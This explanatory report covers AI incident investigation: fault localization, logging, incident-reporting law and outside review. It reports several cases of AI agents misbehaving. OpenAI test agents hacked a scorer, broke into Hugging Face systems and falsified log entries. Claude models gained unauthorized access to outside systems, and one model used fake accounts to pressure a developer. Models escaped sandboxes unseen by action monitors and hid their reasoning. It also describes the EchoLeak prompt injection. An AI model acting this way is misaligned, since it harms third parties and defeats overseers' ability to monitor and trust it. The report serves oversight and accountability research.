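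Locating a single fault requires choosing a rule first. Under the rule that favours the earliest decisive error, the fault might be the rewards agents earned for improper conduct in training. Under the rule about the last chance to recover, it would be closer to the decision to resume testing on 7 July, or to the lack of a monitor in the days after.

The word "rare" is also open to doubt. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain control of the shared service. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, from an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed.

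Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Zvi Mowshowitz inferred that either the problem went beyond the models exposed to the message board, or OpenAI had not restored earlier copies of the others. If the models learned to misbehave from the message board, OpenAI could go back to copies made before May, but if ordinary training rewards the same conduct, the fault will probably return in the next model. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic, and the technical report for containing almost none of the models' own reasoning. The blog post quotes some of it.

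The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement (2026) had described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed their main reason for the attack.

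Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they found errors in its analysis. Logs are also weaker evidence when the component under investigation can alter them, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

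### How the four cases compare

| Case | Time to detect | Time to locate | Certainty of cause | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 3 days after release began | Days to identify the update; a suspected cause within it after 8 days | Low | Prompt change, rollback, new tests |
| Goblins | Unclear, since the habit may predate GPT-5.1 | About four months from the first count to the Nerdy personality | Fairly high | Reward removed, data filtered, personality retired, prompt change |
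| Long-running model | Not published | Not published | Moderate | New tests, more training, monitoring of whole sessions |
| Hugging Face | First signs in late May; alert 8 days after the main break-in began | 1 day from that alert to the link with Hugging Face; over 5 weeks to a full account | High for the events, lower for the role of training | Isolation, monitoring, training, escalation rules |

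The harm these failures did does not explain how well they were diagnosed. The goblin fault was the most trivial and has the best diagnosis, while the sycophantic update, which affected far more people and was more dangerous, still has only a suspected cause. In the sycophancy and Hugging Face cases, engineers quickly found the update or test run involved but had much more trouble establishing what training had contributed.

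OpenAI's repairs after the breach will make that harder to establish. It paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test machines more strictly, extended chain-of-thought monitoring and trained its models against the conduct it had identified. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the model use it covers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the breach, because it was also preparing for Astra, a more capable model.

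Introducing the repairs one at a time would have been reckless after a breach this serious. But because they were introduced together, if the agents now behave, the cause could be either the new training or the barriers that leave them fewer opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI can separate the two by running the retrained model and its predecessor on the same impossible tasks, in a sealed copy of the old test environment, and counting how often each one tries to get out.

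## What oversight gains and loses from a located fault

OpenAI could make its agents safer without knowing which of its repairs had worked, but tracing a failure further can serve other purposes. An engineer may want a smaller repair, and a regulator may want to know who should have acted. Other companies may want to avoid the same failure, and outside reviewers may want to check the company's account. A located fault can serve one of these purposes without serving the rest. For example, Cass's diagnosis of Tessa's off-guideline answer was useful to its own engineers but not to outsiders.

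### Repair a part or restore the old version?

Suppose the charity installs a new input filter that stops 30 more requests for diet plans each week than the old one, but also blocks 200 more harmless questions. If an engineer finds that a new rule about portion sizes is blocking the harmless questions, the charity can change that rule and keep most of the extra protection. If nobody finds the cause, the charity has to choose between the two filters as they stand.

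Many operators would restore the old filter and move on. Rollbacks often work without a diagnosis, as OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic update showed, and Microsoft's engineers often preferred them to correcting code when an incident was urgent. Rolling back first is a reasonable way to stop harm, because keeping a bad version running until engineers understand it exposes users to the fault for longer.

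But a rollback also depends on roughly locating the fault, because it helps only if the fault arrived with the release being undone. It also can't reverse what an agent has already done. For example, withdrawing OpenAI's internal model didn't undo the break-in at Hugging Face.

How far to investigate afterwards depends mostly on whether the operator will want to restore what it removed. If the new filter had caught no extra requests, the charity could delete it without learning what was wrong. Since it catches 30 a week, the charity will probably want to release it again, and without a diagnosis it would have to guess what to change.

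### Accidents with no broken part

Some accident researchers think the search for a faulty part is often a mistake. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that an accident can result from interactions between parts even when none of them is faulty. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, shutting off the engines during the descent. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not allowed for the interaction. Leveson thinks investigators should ask which limits on the system's behaviour nobody enforced, and why.

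In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a physician who studied medical accidents, argues that complex systems always contain many small faults, and that people keep them running by working around those faults. He thinks a disaster requires several faults to combine, so naming a "root cause" satisfies a social need for blame and does not reflect how the accident happened. In *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (2017), Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues argue that hospital investigations tend to look for one cause of one incident in one organization, and often end in weak remedies such as more training.

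These critics are right about the charity's five-message diet plan and the Hugging Face breach. In either case, an investigator who had to name one component would be choosing arbitrarily.

Records of each component can still be useful. The Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could only establish the most probable explanation of its loss. Showing that two parts worked but their combination failed usually takes more evidence than finding one broken part, because an investigator has to rule out a fault in each part and reconstruct what passed between them.

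Cook's warning about repairs is harder to answer, because measures added after an accident make a system more complicated and can create new ways for it to fail. A charity that located a fault after every incident and added a filter to fix it might end up with something like Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, which refused many harmless prompts that every layer had let through when run alone. Sometimes the better response to a located fault is to remove or redesign a part.

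### Sorting causes without choosing one

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw on Leveson's work and on aviation investigations, but they still want to know what each part of the system contributed. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds, and one incident can involve all three.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that help identify it |
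|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the software around the model | Documentation, change logs, logs from each software component |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent received | User prompts, outside content, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its replies and its actions |

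"Cognitive errors" here means visible flaws in an agent's conduct, and the term does not assume that the agent thinks like a person. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors make them possible. The agent's reasoning, replies and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause, whereas a change log mainly helps with system factors and a user's prompt with contextual ones.

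Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data, without the user doing anything. The email was a contextual factor. The software around the model was a system factor, because it didn't stop the malicious text from going in or the private data from coming out. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or that it recognized them and complied anyway. These two errors suggest different repairs, and the public record does not show which one occurred.

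Reiter's method treats diagnoses as competing explanations, whereas Ezell and colleagues' scheme lets an engineer accept all the causes and then ask who can change each one. Microsoft could improve its screening, while a customer could limit which emails Copilot reads. The scheme is less useful for deciding which change would do the most good, and Ezell and colleagues did not test whether two investigators with the same records would reach the same answer.

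### Learning from several incidents

A located fault can also help people uninvolved in the original failure if they can recognize the same fault elsewhere. Public databases rarely contain enough detail for this. Ezell and colleagues cite a Korean chatbot that insulted minority groups. A classification based on public information attributed this to "distributional bias", but fuller records might have shown whether the instructions to human raters had biased the feedback. They also cite a self-driving vehicle that crashed twice, once after unexpected braking and once after misreading a stop sign. A coarse database could file both crashes under the same harm and cause.

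Better categories may not solve the problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that reasonable people classify the same incident differently, and that categories based on today's technology soon go out of date. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, none of which covers all its entries.

A company can learn more by comparing a few well-recorded incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had given it to them. Together, the cases suggested a problem with how the partner set up its tests, while any one of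 them might have looked like an isolated mistake.

A fifth incident shows that the setting was only part of the explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Correcting the partner's setting would not have prevented this incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

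The comparison rules out a simple repair that would have looked sufficient if Anthropic had studied only the first four cases. It does not prove that the models were at fault in those cases, because the tests also differed in other ways.

### What useful records cost

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component by default, with times, locations and anonymized user identifiers. For the charity, that would mean a detailed archive of conversations with people who have eating disorders. A leak could do more damage than many of the failures the archive was meant to explain. Removing names gives limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymized or aggregated data.

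Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a limited time, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does riskier work. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping organizations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. Some customers could arrange for the company to store nothing.

The charity could keep filter scores, thresholds and version numbers for a year but delete the text after 30 days. The remaining records would be enough to notice a filter that had started giving every message the same score. They would not show whether a filter had been right to block a particular recipe. A user who complains could choose to send in the conversation, as Maxwell did with her screenshots, but someone who never realizes the advice was bad will not complain. Some faults will therefore stay unlocated,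 and a charity with such vulnerable users may be right to accept that.

Even a complete log may be less informative than it used to be. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats investigating incidents as part of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use. Investigators rely heavily on the reasoning that models write down before they act. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical study behind that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some are weakening faster than they expected.

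*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

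If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing anything, its decisive mistake may not appear in the log. Ezell and colleagues had warned that written reasoning does not always match the computation behind an answer. An investigator would then have to rely more on the model's actions, but those can be hard to interpret too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what a model can reach, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45 per cent of the escapes attempted by Claude Mythos 5.2. For earlier models, fewer than 15 per cent of attempts succeeded unnoticed. The 45 per cent figure excludes the many rounds in which the model refused to try, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

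A filter's score or a tool's record of a command does not depend on how the model describes what it did, which strengthens the case for boundaries outside the model. But these records mostly show what happened, so an investigator who wants to know why may have to rerun the case.

### What the law asks for

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The table summarizes three of them, mostly as Sidhu and colleagues describe them.

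| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2026 in the original Act, but the EU has moved to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems |
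| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most capable models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Due in January 2027 |

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Since August 2025, a separate part of the Act has required companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, companies would report the chain of events and a "root cause analysis", including the factors that contributed to the model's output. The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the root cause analysis. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to carry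 one out.

California's SB 53 requires less: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. A company could comply fully without knowing which component failed.

The short deadlines make sense for detection, but companies often need longer to find a cause. OpenAI suspected a cause of its model's sycophancy within days, but took months to find the cause of the goblins. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's approach allows for this. Companies report what went wrong and the likely cause first, and give the definitive cause in a later report. Regulators should make it easy for companies to revise the suspected cause between reports, or a company may defend its first guess long after the evidence contradicts it.

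The laws also leave out many of the failures that would be most useful to study. The EU's definition covers harm that has happened, not near misses such as a dangerous reply that a user recognized and ignored. California includes some failures that have harmed nobody, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and materially increase catastrophic risk.

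Under that wording, the Hugging Face breach would probably have to qualify through the clause about deception, because nobody is known to have been injured. The agents were taking a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether the test was designed to elicit the agents' behavior, and also about whether the breach raised the risk of a catastrophe. The diagnosis may therefore affect whether a company has to report an incident, which gives the company a reason to prefer some diagnoses.

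### Can outsiders check the answer?

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, doubts that AI safety is ready for outside verification. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An auditor who signs off on an opaque judgement adds little evidence.

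A claim about where a fault lies is easier to check than a general claim of safety. If a company blames a line in a prompt, an outsider with access to the system can repeat the ablation. This answers only part of Cotra's objection, because explaining a past failure is easier than estimating the risk of one that has not happened. But published diagnoses would give reviewers a record of how often a company's explanations pass such tests.

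Reviewers need more than the company's own account. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk for METR using only Anthropic's internal risk report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal report also contained examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, which readers of the public version could not have known because it left those examples out.

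Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. The terms were better for METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers had extensive unpublished data and could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether it mattered to their findings. They again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

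Preparing records for outsiders can uncover a failure. Anthropic found its first three cases of unauthorized access by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only while assembling transcripts for METR, because the first search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI, where the outside investigators reached major findings only after the company supplied more complete data.

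Evaluators with access to the same evidence may still disagree. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic and AISI both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved, or the newer models might have detected that they were being tested. Running the old and new models on versions of the task with more and fewer signs of a test would help distinguish these explanations.

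### Accountability and scapegoats

Locating a fault can show who could have prevented the failure. If Tessa's bad advice came from the generative feature, people can ask who approved the feature, or if it came from the scripts, who wrote them. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) similarly argues that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it.

When a fault is traced to one part, that part can also become a scapegoat. A company may blame whatever is easiest to replace. Critics suspected xAI of this when it blamed three lines of Grok's prompt and cleared the model. Anthropic could have blamed the partner that misconfigured its tests, but that would have diverted attention from Anthropic's own security checks and from what its models did once they were online.

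Blame can also deprive investigators of evidence. Leveson calls it the enemy of safety, and an engineer who expects to lose their job over a faulty filter has a reason not to log the filter's mistakes. International rules on aviation accidents address this problem by making prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and leaving liability to other proceedings. AI companies could do the same with internal investigations, though courts might still demand the records.

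Giving up on localization would not prevent scapegoating, because when nobody knows which part failed, the blame can easily fall on the user or the most junior person involved. Asking for more than a name is a better protection. The charity's account of a missed block should identify the filter that passed the request, explain why testing did not reveal the gap, say who could have fixed it, and report whether the failure stopped when an engineer changed only that filter.

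### Responsibility before anything fails

Designers can also assign responsibility in advance. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes teams of AI agents safer. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

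No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Even if the program discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. The researchers compared how a single agent and a team of nine, all running on the same model, handled this conflict. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

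With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety problems. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Each programmer could follow its instructions and still leave the patients unprotected, much as the charity's layers did with the five-message diet plan.

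Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, and neither did having programmers review each other's work or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Making one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked on three of the five models but gave uneven results on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Teams came into the range of single agents on every model when they had both a safety lead and a document, written by the manager, that set out what the whole system had to achieve.

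The range included single agents the researchers had told to take responsibility for safety, so the remedy probably did more than remind the team to care about safety. The lead also had authority to act, which may matter as much as the title. In the reporting arrangement, the manager was responsible for deciding what to do about problems but depended on programmers who might never test the finished program.

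The study measured how well the teams protected patients, not how easily an investigator could trace their mistakes. But the same arrangement should help with both, because investigators would have an obvious place to start when the whole system fails. They should still look further, since the manager may have divided the work badly or given the lead too little information.

The charity could put one engineer in charge of whole conversations, with a written standard and permission to change any of the three layers. An engineer who only received reports from three separate teams would be in the project manager's position, which was not enough in the experiment.
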